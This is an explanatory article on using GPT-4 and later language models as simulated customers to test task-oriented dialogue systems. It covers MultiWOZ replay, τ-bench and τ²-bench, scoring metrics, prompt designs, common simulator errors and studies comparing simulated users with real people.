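# GPT-4 as a Simulated User for Testing Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems: What Success and Satisfaction Scores Show

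## Task-oriented dialogue systems and how they are tested

A task-oriented dialogue system is a computer program that helps a person complete a specific task through conversation, such as booking a hotel room, changing a flight or returning an order. Developers test these systems before customers depend on them, and many now do so by having a large language model play the customer. A large language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was an early choice for this role. The developers then score the finished conversations on whether the system fulfilled the customer's request, how long it took, and how satisfied a person would have been.

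Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, distinguish task-oriented dialogue systems from conversational agents, which chat without a task and whose designers welcome long conversations. A task-oriented system works in a restricted domain and ideally satisfies the user in as few exchanges as possible. The user states a goal, and the system asks for any missing information.

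*Large Language Models as User-Agents for Evaluating Task-Oriented-Dialogue Systems* (Kazi, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of such a goal. A simulated customer wants to book a three-star hotel in Cambridge with a moderate price and free wifi, for six people and four nights from Sunday, and wants the booking's reference number. The reference number is a request, a fact the user wants from the system. The other details are constraints, which the user gives the system to narrow the search or specify the booking. Researchers call the blanks these details fill "slots", so price range is a slot and "moderate" is its value. The system succeeds if it meets every constraint and supplies every requested fact. Success is rarely this easy to check when testing a general chatbot.

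### Three ways to test a system

The cheapest way to test a dialogue system is to replay conversations that people have already had. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known collection, with 10,438 written conversations between a tourist and a clerk at a city information centre. They cover seven domains: attractions, hospitals, police, hotels, restaurants, taxis and trains. Crowd workers played both roles. One read a goal and typed as the tourist, while the other searched a database through a web form and typed as the clerk. This arrangement is known as Wizard of Oz because a person stands in for the machine. The researchers sometimes made the tourist's first constraints impossible to meet, so that the tourist had to fall back on a second choice.

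To test a system on MultiWOZ, the tester feeds it the tourist's recorded lines and collects its replies. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the system offered something suitable, and the success rate is the share in which it also answered every request. BLEU measures how much the wording of the replies overlaps with the clerk's.

Replay is limited because the tourist's lines never change. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a request for Indian food. In the recording, the clerk found five Indian restaurants and asked about the price range, and the tourist answered that expensive would be great. Suppose the system under test finds the same five restaurants but reasonably asks which part of town the user prefers. The replay still supplies the next recorded line, so the user answers a question about area with a remark about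 price. Cheng and colleagues call this "policy mismatch", a policy being the strategy by which a speaker decides what to do next. The system's question shares few words with the clerk's, which lowers its BLEU score, and the system then has to continue a conversation that no longer makes sense.

When a simulated user answered in place of the recording, the success rate of one system, MTTOD, rose from 85.4% to 91.0%. Another system, UBAR, overtook MTTOD, which had led on replay. Fixing the mismatch may not explain the whole rise, because the simulated user had learned from the same MultiWOZ conversations as the systems and may have been easier to serve than the recorded tourists. Davidson, Romeo and colleagues (2023) point out in *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* that replay also limits testing to domains with existing recordings.

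Human participants can answer whatever the system asks. In laboratory tests, they carry out a set task under supervision, which gives the researcher control but only loosely resembles real use. Other tests take place in the field. For the Spoken Dialogue Challenge, the organisers redirected evening calls for Pittsburgh bus times to the competing systems and asked the callers for feedback. Crowdsourcing platforms have since made recruitment easier. However, according to Deriu and colleagues, laboratory participants forget parts of the goal and so misjudge whether they reached it, users interpret the same survey question differently, and voluntary feedback in the field is probably skewed towards conversations that went well.

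Tests with human users are also expensive. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to test one system on 165 customer-service tasks, with three people per task. A developer who changes the system every week cannot repeat a study of that size after each change.

The third method uses a simulated user, which in its current form is a language model with a hidden instruction, called the scenario, that describes the user's identity, goal and the conditions attached to that goal. The model replies to what the system actually wrote, which largely removes policy mismatch, and it can run through hundreds of tasks overnight. However, it may not behave as a person would.

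### From agendas to prompts

Researchers were building simulated users before large language models existed, mostly to train dialogue systems. A system that learns by trial and error needs far more conversations than anyone would pay people to hold; one typical run took 60,000. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes the simulated user's state as a pair, S = (A, G). The goal G = (C, R) consists of constraints and requests, such as a central bar that serves beer, and its name, address and phone number. The agenda A is a stack of things still to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn the program takes n items off the top, where n is a random number, usually small, that sets how much the user volunteers at once. The system's reply then adds new items to the stack. If the system offers a wine bar and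 asks about price, a correction ("no, beer") goes on top, with the answer about price beneath it. The program exchanged coded acts such as inform(area = central) instead of sentences, and its designers set the probabilities by hand. A system trained this way then served 40 people and found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations. This is good evidence for the trained system, but weaker evidence that the simulated user could have predicted how people would fare, which is what a test requires.

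An agenda is easy to inspect, but a domain expert has to build it. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) contrasts this trade-off with the opacity of neural simulators. Researchers turned to neural networks so that the simulated user's behaviour would come from data. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a general-purpose language model, by training it further on MultiWOZ. Their simulated user took its unfinished goals and the conversation so far as input, replied in ordinary language, and stopped once no goals remained. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, also built on T5. They tested whether the simulated user ranked better and worse versions of a system in the same order as people did, which is closer to what a tester needs. However, fine-tuning requires annotated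 conversations, which developers seldom have for a new domain. Rewarding success can also distort behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues trained the simulated user and the system together with success as the reward, the success rate reached nearly 98%. Davidson and colleagues argue that a very high success rate may count against a simulated user, because it can come from an artificially efficient exchange of information.

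Davidson and colleagues gave an existing language model two sample conversations and a new goal, without fine-tuning it, and let it continue as the user. This works wherever someone can write down goals, but their best model, GPT-NeoX-20B, reached a success rate of only 25% on MultiWOZ and had particular trouble with complicated goals. A year later, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, gave GPT-4 a scenario in a few lines of plain English and got fluent, open-ended customer dialogue. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) brought back the agenda stack from older simulators and put it inside a prompted model, because with plain prompting the user could forget goals or give away details too early. With a large Qwen3 model as the user, the stack improved a model-judged score for faithful behaviour in both retail and airline tasks. With only the simulation method changed, the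 success rate of the system under test rose from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail and fell from 47.2% to 42.4% in airline. Other researchers train a model specifically to act as the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained on real conversations between people and assistants and found that the more realistic users substantially lowered the assistants' measured performance.

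### Playing the user and judging the conversation

In these tests, a language model can act as the player, which writes the user's side of the conversation, or as the judge, which scores a finished conversation. "Evaluated with GPT-4" can mean either, and a model that does one job well may not do the other well. For example, a model may write stilted customer messages but still recognise when a booking has been completed.

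In τ-bench, GPT-4 played the customers of an airline and an online shop, and a program judged the system by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and checking that the system's replies contained any required facts. Kazi and colleagues instead used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older model, as the user and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 gave each conversation a 1 if the system had completed all the user's requests and a 0 if not, and its scores matched those of human annotators in 90% of 50 conversations.

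What counts as success depends on the scorer. Kazi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the system on what the simulated user asked for, since the user might misread its instructions or leave something out. In the Cambridge hotel conversation they print to demonstrate their framework, the simulated user asks for a moderate price, free wifi and three stars, accepts a booking and says goodbye. It never mentions the six people, four nights or Sunday specified in its goal. A judge that considers only the user's requests could fairly pass the system, while a check against the original goal would fail it. The mistake began with the user, although a more careful system would have asked about the dates before booking.

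Both studies also used GPT-4 models in a third role, as the system under test. In part of Kazi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 therefore judged conversations in which GPT-4 was also the system being tested. Readers of such results need to know which model played each role.

### What the scores are meant to measure

The success rate is the share of conversations that achieve the user's goal according to a given scoring rule. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing that rule, as the hotel booking example shows.

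Efficiency is how much time or effort a conversation takes the user, usually measured in turns or elapsed time. It needs to be considered alongside success, because a system that ends conversations immediately would look efficient without completing any tasks. Schatzmann and colleagues accounted for this by including all the turns from failed conversations when they averaged the turns to completion.

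Satisfaction is how content the user is with the conversation, rated on an ordered scale such as one to five. The rating can come from the participant, an outside annotator, or a model, but annotators and models can only estimate the participant's experience. When the user is simulated, no customer has had an experience to report, so the rating can only be a prediction of what a person would have felt.

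Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure, which here usually means whether a result from simulation would hold with human users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separates two forms of it. Concurrent validity means that tests with simulated users give similar results to tests with real conversations, and content validity means that the simulated conversations resemble real ones. A simulation can have concurrent validity without content validity. For example, a simulated user that explains itself too clearly but gives up too soon might produce a realistic success rate by accident, and that agreement might not hold for another system. The paper finds that researchers often check only concurrent validity.

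A score is reliable if it stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. Reliability is a concern with language models because they choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same scenario can go differently. A score can also be reliable without being valid. If a simulated user states its entire goal in its first message every time, the scores may be very consistent, but few real customers behave that way. Yao and colleagues use "reliability" to mean a system's ability to succeed at the same task repeatedly, whereas here it means a property of the test.

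### Which models "GPT-4" covers

GPT-4 is a family of models. τ-bench used gpt-4-0613, a version from June 2023, to simulate the customer. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini came later. A finding about one model may not hold for the others, so the exact version matters.

As of December 2026, all of these models are several generations old, and researchers now use newer ones to simulate users. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, used GPT-5.4 to generate the conversations for its human evaluation. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the 2026 shutdowns, a developer reports that two preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo stopped working on 26 March 2026. After what OpenAI calls "shutdown", a model no longer accepts requests through the standard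 programming interface, so an outside researcher who wants to repeat a test that relied on it has to use a different model as the simulated user.

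## How GPT-4 plays the user

A language model that plays a customer keeps no memory between messages. Each time the dialogue system replies, a controlling program resends the model's instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the customer's next message. All the details about the customer and the request come from that text.

### One conversation from start to finish

Yao and colleagues illustrate τ-bench with a scenario for Mei Davis, a customer of the online shop who lives in zip code 80217. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model must mention both requests together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The scenario ends with the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

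The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange on a delivered order. She would get $54.04 back by returning the bottle but save only $41.64 through the exchanges, so the return is the only outcome that fits both the policy and her preference. She does not know the policy and has to learn from the system that she must choose.

A run of this scenario would go roughly as follows. The controlling program puts the scenario into the model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The model writes an opening message, perhaps a short request to return one item and exchange two others. The system under test receives only that message. The policy requires it to identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else, so it asks for this information. The scenario contains no email address, so the simulated user should give the name and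 zip code. The system then finds the customer and her order by calling its tools, small programs that read or change the shop's records. The simulated user doesn't see these calls or their results.

When the system says it can do only one of the two things, the program adds that message to the history and sends the updated history to the model. The model then has to follow a later line of its scenario and ask how much each option would save. The system gives both amounts, the simulated user chooses the return, and the system lists the details and asks for a "yes" before it changes the record. Once the simulated user has no more requests, the model writes a stop marker, a fixed string that the program recognises, and the conversation ends. A scoring program then compares the result with the correct outcome.

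| | Scenario | Conversation | Policy and tools | Database | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | Sees it | Sees it | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| System under test | Hidden | Sees it | Sees them | Only through its tools | Hidden |
| Scoring program | Not used | The system's messages | Not used | Final state | Sees it |

Because the user cannot see the records, it has to rely on the system for prices and stock. If the system misstates how much the exchange would save, the user may reasonably choose the wrong option. Yao and colleagues count that as the system's failure.

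### Settings and cost

In τ-bench, gpt-4-0613 plays the user at a temperature of 1.0, while the system runs at 0.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely next word, and at 1.0 it samples words in proportion to their probabilities. GPT-4, playing Mei Davis, therefore phrases her request differently on each run, and a system that succeeds every time has handled all the versions. The successor to τ-bench, *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), sets both temperatures to 0, which should make repeated runs more alike but exposes the system to less variety.

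If the user never writes the stop marker, the conversation ends after 30 system actions. Tool calls and messages both count, so a system that looks up many records can reach the limit while the user waits. Kazi and colleagues also set a limit of 30, but counted turns of conversation.

In 2024, simulating the user in τ-bench cost $0.23 per retail task, and running the system with GPT-4o cost $0.38. Simulating the user once for all 115 retail tasks therefore cost about $26. A year later, Barres and colleagues paid about $0.06 per task to simulate the user with GPT-4.1, though on a different mix of tasks.

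### Writing a scenario with one answer

Comparing the final records with one correct outcome works only if every faithful run of the scenario produces the same records. If a scenario does not name a payment method, for example, the simulated user may choose a gift card on one run and a credit card on the next. The records would then differ even though neither the simulated user nor the system had made a mistake.

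Yao and colleagues drafted each scenario by hand, ran it with GPT-4 Turbo as the system, and reworded it after reading the conversation, repeating these steps until they found no ambiguity. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and rechecked any that the system rarely or never completed. They acknowledge that tuning the user's instructions on conversations with one model may have introduced a bias. The wording may suit GPT-4 Turbo's way of asking questions better than that of other systems.

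This work is why such test sets are small. The airline half of τ-bench has only 50 tasks. For the new phone-support tasks in τ²-bench, the researchers wrote small problems, such as a phone left in airplane mode, and had a program combine them into 2,285 tasks with known solutions. They used 114 of these.

### Prompt designs

The prompt contains the scenario and instructions for how the model should behave as a customer. Researchers have tried several versions of these instructions.

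Early prompts had to make a general text-completion model write only one speaker's turns. Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, prompted the model with sample conversations and a new goal, as Davidson and colleagues did. They ended the prompt with a label for the customer's turn, so the model would most likely continue with something a customer would write. A program then removed any text that wasn't the customer's.

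Kazi and colleagues compared three designs for the simulated user, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The first was a plain prompt with an instruction and one sample conversation. The second added an instruction to write out reasoning before each message, and its sample conversation showed how. The third kept the reasoning and added a checklist of the parts of the user's goal, which the model wrote at the start and updated as the conversation went on. They added the checklist because the simulator built by Davidson and colleagues tended to stop early or get stuck in loops.

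The simulated user behaved noticeably differently under each design. With the plain prompt, it almost always gave its goal piece by piece, asking for a train from Cambridge and only afterwards mentioning that it wanted to go to Norwich. It also often ignored the system's reply and moved on to its next item. When the model reasoned first, the user took the reply into account and repeated its goal if the reply was unsatisfactory. With the checklist, it also negotiated, for example by asking about the east of Cambridge when no table was available in the west. With either of the longer prompts, the user usually put several details into one request.

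The results do not clearly show which design is best. Kazi and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure the share of each goal's key phrases that came up in the conversation. With Llama 3 as the system, the plain prompt scored 89%, the reasoning prompt 77%, and a prompt labelled "verbose", which appears to be the checklist, 83%. However, the check accepts a phrase from either speaker and ignores whether it came at a sensible moment, so a simulated user can score well by reading out its list regardless of the replies. Human annotators rated the naturalness of the user's messages almost equally, at 3.12 out of 5 for both the plain and reasoning prompts and 3.00 for the checklist.

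GPT-4's willingness to negotiate can also lead to bookings that don't meet the user's goal. A real customer might accept a restaurant in the east, but that booking is wrong if the goal allows only the west.

The user prompt in τ²-bench gives the model rules instead of sample conversations. The model must write one message at a time, put the scenario in its own words, and hold back details until the system asks for them. It must treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown and never make it up. The prompt includes three stop markers: one for a completed goal, one for a transfer to another agent, and one for a situation the scenario does not cover.

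Barres and colleagues also divided the scenario into parts: the reason for the call, what the user knows, what the user does not know, and how to respond as the conversation develops. One airline customer, Sophia Silva, wants to book the same flight she took on 10 May. She knows her user ID but not the flight number. She will pay up to $500 and should drop the second passenger only if the price is higher. Listing what the customer does not know lets the model truthfully say that she doesn't know, when it might otherwise make up an answer.

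### Training the simulated user

Another way to keep a model in its role is to train it on real conversations. Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, did this with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They trained one simulator on 2,500 tourist conversations from MultiWOZ and another on 2,500 phone calls about car servicing. Each simulator learned to produce the customer's next line, given the goal and everything said so far.

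Three annotators then read 45 MultiWOZ conversations by the trained user and 45 by Flan-T5, a smaller model given only a prompt and two examples. The trained user invented content in 36% of its conversations and repeated itself in 6%, compared with 73% and 69% for Flan-T5. Its inventions were also milder, because it tended to ask for an extra fact, such as a restaurant's phone number, whereas Flan-T5 made up locations and pickup times that ruined the conversation. Even so, 53% of the trained user's conversations ended with part of the goal unmet, compared with 78% for Flan-T5. Some of these failures were the system's fault. In one, the user reported a robbery, and the system thanked the user and tried to close the conversation.

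No GPT-4 model was tested, so these figures do not show that a trained model plays the user better than GPT-4. The nearest comparison is with GPT-3.5, which had two examples in its prompt and reached a success rate of 19% on MultiWOZ, compared with 29% for the trained user. An agenda-based simulator designed for the same test software reached 83%, but Terragni and colleagues point out that such scores reflect how well the user and the system communicate and do not directly measure the quality of the user.

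The trained simulator does worse on tasks outside its training data. With the full set of car-servicing calls, it conveyed the right kind of request in 86% to 97% of the conversations about rescheduling an appointment. When Sekulić and colleagues left rescheduling out of the training data, this fell to 34% for the easy version of the task and to zero for both hard versions. Each new service would therefore need its own training conversations. Training did teach the simulator the trade's vocabulary, such as "waiter" for a customer who stays at the dealership during the service. Explaining such terms in a prompt did not work consistently.

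### Generated user profiles

A trained simulator imitates the users in its data. Ahmad, Hillmann and Möller (*Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, 2025) wanted to test a system on a wider range of people, so they had language models invent the users as well. Their system, StudyBot, advises prospective students about degree programmes at the Technische Universität Berlin. They asked GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to each write 100 profiles that were diverse but reflected the real world. The prompt gave both models the same template, with blanks for age, gender, origin, interests, personality and goals. It also included a running count of the values already used.

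GPT-4o made all 100 applicants want a master's degree, although the template also offered a bachelor's degree, an exchange and "not sure". The o1 profiles covered all four options. GPT-4o produced 61 women and 31 men, and o1 produced 45 of each, while about 65% of the university's actual students are men. Both models gave their users low scores for neuroticism, the tendency to worry, so a test based on these profiles would include few anxious applicants. Asking a model for diverse profiles evidently does not guarantee them, so a developer should tabulate the profiles before using them.

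It is also unclear how much a profile affects the conversation. GPT-4o played 57 of the o1 customers in conversations with StudyBot. Customers with a formal style averaged 12.1 words per message, and those with an informal style averaged 12.7. GPT-4o also judged during each conversation whether the customer had met its goals, and the conversation ended when it judged that the goals were met or after 20 turns. By this measure StudyBot succeeded in 82% of conversations, but no human checked how GPT-4o played the customers or judged the results.

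Profiles may matter more when they bear directly on the task. Barres and colleagues wrote two for their phone-support tasks. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with everyday phone functions, and the other is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling and worries that restarting the phone will delete family photos. Systems tended to do better with the administrator. With no profile, they did about as well as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving the profile out does not produce a customer of average difficulty.

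### How the role fails

Simulated users sometimes end a conversation too early. The simulator that Davidson and colleagues built with the older GPT-NeoX-20B often said goodbye after one or two of its tasks. With PPTOD as the dialogue system, the simulator's success rate was 48% for goals with one task and 3% for goals with five, although only 29 conversations had five. GPT-4.1 makes a subtler version of this mistake. In a shop conversation from τ²-bench, it confirmed a change to its order and wrote the stop marker in the same message, which ended the conversation before the system could make the change.

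The software that runs the test can also end conversations early. Sekulić and colleagues found that theirs closed the conversation whenever the user said thanks, so a user who thanked the system for a flight and then asked for a hotel never got the hotel. They removed the rule and reran the earlier experiments.

The simulated user can get stuck in a loop. In one conversation printed by Davidson and colleagues, it asks for a table for three at 12:30 on Saturday, then for a cinema in the centre, then for the same table again, and so on until the transcript ends. Since each message goes back into the prompt, repetition makes further repetition more likely. The dialogue system can be equally responsible. It got stuck in about a fifth of the conversations that Sekulić and colleagues annotated.

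**Inventing goals and facts.** The looping customer had been told to find an expensive European restaurant and get its address, phone number and area, not to book a table or visit a cinema. GPT-4 models also invent things, though often on a smaller scale. In a τ-bench conversation, the system asks the customer, Mei Kovacs, for her email address. Her scenario doesn't include one, so the model playing her makes one up from her user ID. The system finds no customer with that address and asks for her name and zip code instead, and the conversation recovers.

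**Dropping constraints.** Another τ-bench customer, Mei Patel, has mistyped her address and wants to correct it on her account and on all her orders. When the system asks which order to check, she mentions only the one with a jigsaw puzzle. The system corrects the account and that order but leaves the wrong address on the other one. Yao and colleagues present this as a failure by the system, which they say should have checked the rest, although the user never asked it to.

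**Approving an offer without checking it.** Mei Kovacs also wants to exchange her medium-brightness desk lamp for a dimmer one. The system offers two lamps as matching her preferences, one medium and one low, and states the brightness of each. She picks the medium one and confirms the exchange when the system repeats the details. The system should not have offered the medium lamp, but the correct one was next to it on the list.

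It is difficult to assign blame in examples like these. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed shop conversations with GPT-4o as the system. They attributed four to typos or ambiguities in the scenarios and 36 to the system, citing both the lamp and the address as examples of system failures. They argue that real customers also forget things and approve offers carelessly, and that a good system should cope. This argument is fair when the customer does not know the shop's policy, but less convincing when the simulated user departs from its scenario, because the score then depends partly on how well GPT-4 follows instructions. One system could also face more of these user mistakes than another by chance.

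### Giving the user a phone

In the shop and airline tasks, the user can only talk. Barres and colleagues added a set of telecom tasks in which the user also has a simulated phone, with 30 tools for checking or changing its settings. The phone is a program whose database is separate from the phone company's customer records. The system can change those records but has no access to the phone, so it has to tell the user what to do.

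In one task, a customer called John Smith has had no phone service for several hours. Before the conversation starts, the program turns on airplane mode and unseats the SIM card. The scenario mentions neither fault. When the system asks about the phone's connection, the model calls a tool to check it and reports that airplane mode is on. The model turns airplane mode off at the system's request, but the status bar still shows no signal. A further check shows that the phone does not recognise the SIM card. The model reseats the card, the signal returns, and the model says that the problem is solved. To score the task, a program checks whether the phone has service.

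The simulated user gets facts about the phone from a program, so it does not need to imagine them, and the prompt forbids it to make up results. It can perform only the actions that the tools provide, and only when the system requests them. If the system requests several at once, the user should ask to take them one at a time. The scenario defines what counts as a solution, such as a signal in the status bar, so the user does not have to guess when to stop. Because the tools return plain descriptions, the user can report a problem without diagnosing it.

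The same limits make the simulated user more competent than many real callers. A person may read the wrong icon or misunderstand an instruction, but the phone always gives the model an accurate reading to pass on, even when the model is playing a worried librarian. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly model the difference between expert and novice users.

Working through a user is much harder for the system than working alone. When GPT-4.1 controlled the phone itself, without a user, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher. For o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the difference was 25 points. Most of this gap may reflect the difficulty of giving instructions, but mistakes by the simulated user would also lower the score.

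### An audit of user errors

Barres and colleagues also measured how often the simulated user made errors. Two annotators reviewed each conversation alongside the simulated user's instructions. For every user message, they checked whether it followed the general rules and the scenario, used any tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. They classed an error as critical if it made the task impossible for the system to complete, and as benign otherwise.

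| | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All user errors | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| Critical user errors | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |
| Broke a rule of conversation, such as turn-taking | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a detail | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Left out a required instruction | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Ended too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Each percentage is the number of errors divided by the number of conversations. If some conversations contained more than one error, the share of conversations with errors is lower than the percentage given.

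Most of the critical errors in the shop and airline tasks came from GPT-4 leaving out an instruction or ending the conversation too early. Invented details and turn-taking errors were usually harmless. One simulated airline customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but asked the system to look for other flights instead, so no system could have completed the task as intended. If critical errors occur in 12% or 13% of conversations, even a perfect system could not score above about 88%, and small differences between systems near that limit would mean little.

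The paper is inconsistent about critical errors in telecom. According to the caption of its error table, annotators reported none, but the table lists three and the text twice gives the rate as 6%. An appendix also includes an example of one, so 6% is almost certainly correct.

In all eight telecom errors, the user wrote the transfer marker before the system had made the transfer. This was critical only when the task required a transfer. The phone seems to have prevented other mistakes, but the model still controlled the stop markers. A controlling program that let the system finish its action before closing the conversation might prevent these errors too.

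The audit does not prove that the phone caused the improvement, because the telecom tasks also differ in subject and a program generated them, whereas people wrote the shop and airline scenarios. Giving tools to the shop and airline users would be a more direct test, but Barres and colleagues have not yet tried it. The error counts are also small. The difference between eight and 20 errors in the same number of conversations is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between three and six critical errors could easily be.

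The annotators assessed conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the system, and the shop and airline tasks had been through a round of corrections since the original τ-bench. The audit therefore doesn't measure the error rate of gpt-4-0613, which played the user in 2024.

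## How simulated users behave compared with people

A simulated user can follow its scenario without error and still behave unlike any real customer. The τ²-bench audit could not reveal this because it checked GPT-4.1's behavior only against its instructions. Revealing it requires comparing simulated users with people who attempt the same tasks with the same system, as Zhou and colleagues did on τ-bench.

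### The same tasks with people

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, was the system under test in all 165 airline and shop tasks. The 451 people who played the customers came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A side panel showed them the scenario and some rules for role-playing. They chatted with the system one message at a time and typed a stop command when they thought the task was over. They then answered a survey about whether the task had succeeded, how efficient and human-like the system seemed, and whether they would use it again.

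The participants formed three separate groups, each covering all the tasks, and held 495 conversations in total. Comparing the groups shows how much people differ among themselves, and so how closely a simulator could reasonably match them. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers. Eighteen were proprietary, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and nine were open models. The other four were models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation.

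GPT-5 screened the human conversations for careless role-playing and survey answers, and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, six of which a researcher would have kept. If GPT-5 rejected some participants who were only terse or grumpy, the remaining conversations include too few such people, and the true gap between simulated users and people is wider than the measured one. Participants could also see traces of the system's tool calls, which simulated users could not, and this may have affected the human results.

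### An index of likeness

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in an index that runs from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six scores. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these is itself an average of simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain "please", "thanks" or "sorry". If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

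Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two values are equal and 0 when only one side shows the behaviour. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word, compared with 15.3% of people's, so the score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

The fifth score is based on the outcome calibration error. To calculate this error, the researchers group tasks by difficulty and take the weighted average gap between success rates with simulated and with human users. The sixth score measures how closely the model's survey answers match the participants'.

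| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 31.5 | 40.6 | 47.3 | 45.1 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 77.4 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 90.4 | 87.7 | 82.8 | 88.1 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
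| **Index** | **92.7** | **71.2** | **72.1** | **73.5** | **76.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, scored highest of the 31 models at 76.0, well below the 92.7 that the human groups scored against one another. GPT-4o did worst on style but came within two points of people on outcome calibration. Though it wrote very unlike a customer, the system succeeded about as often with it as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. GPT-4o therefore had some concurrent validity but little content validity, a difference its overall score of 71.2 does not show.

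### GPT-4o as a customer

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Nearly a third of the messages people typed were very short, such as a name and a zip code or just "No". GPT-4o almost always wrote full sentences.

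Conversations printed in the study illustrate the last two rows. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a luggage set for the same set in red. The human participant asks whether that is possible, then gives a name and zip code. GPT-4o's messages include a question about being cursed with bad luck, a remark about crossing its fingers, and a plea that an email address will work. Some τ-bench scenarios, such as the one for Mei Davis, prescribe a mood, and GPT-4o may have been overacting.

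Simulated users can make it much easier than people do for a system to recover from a mistake. In one airline task, the system pulls up the wrong reservation for a human participant, who says so, gives another number, answers a request for confirmation with just "No", and writes "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o plays the same customer, the system tells it that a booking is for Seattle and Dallas, although the trip in question is from New York to Chicago. GPT-4o apologises and asks for help finding the right booking, but in the same message it approves adding three bags to the Dallas one. Zhou and colleagues call the overall effect an "easy mode", and most of the general-purpose models they tested produced higher success rates than people.

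Similar habits appear outside customer service. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked 146 people to plan trips, meals, gifts or a course of learning with an AI assistant. They compared 2,124 of these conversations with 1,856 in which GPT models played the user. The simulated users wrote about 178 tokens (words or parts of words) per message, while people wrote about 37. GPT-4o classified the behaviour in each conversation, and people who checked a sample agreed with its classifications at least 89% of the time.

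| Share of conversations | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite in tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

Most people took the assistant's answer and moved on without giving feedback. GPT-4's habit of promising is the most troubling for testing, because a user who treats every suggestion as settled will also accept a wrong one. GPT-4 did this while playing Mei Kovacs, when it accepted a lamp of the wrong brightness from the shop.

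People were assigned at random to models from several companies, while simulated users always talked to GPT models, whose replies were less than half as long. Within the human conversations, however, the pattern was much the same whichever company's model replied. Wang and colleagues also found that both groups usually began with a broad plan and then went into detail (94% of human conversations and 84% of simulated ones). The exception was gift-giving, where more than half of the simulated users never got to the detail.

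### Front-loading

Front-loading means giving the system most of the needed details at the start instead of as they become relevant. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a simulated customer called Sarah Johnson might open with her full name, email address, order number and order date, whereas a real customer is more likely to write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah."

With the first message, the system does not have to work out which details are missing, ask for them in a sensible order, or handle a customer who can't find the order number. A system that never asks for missing details could therefore pass every test with the simulated Sarah and still fail with the real one.

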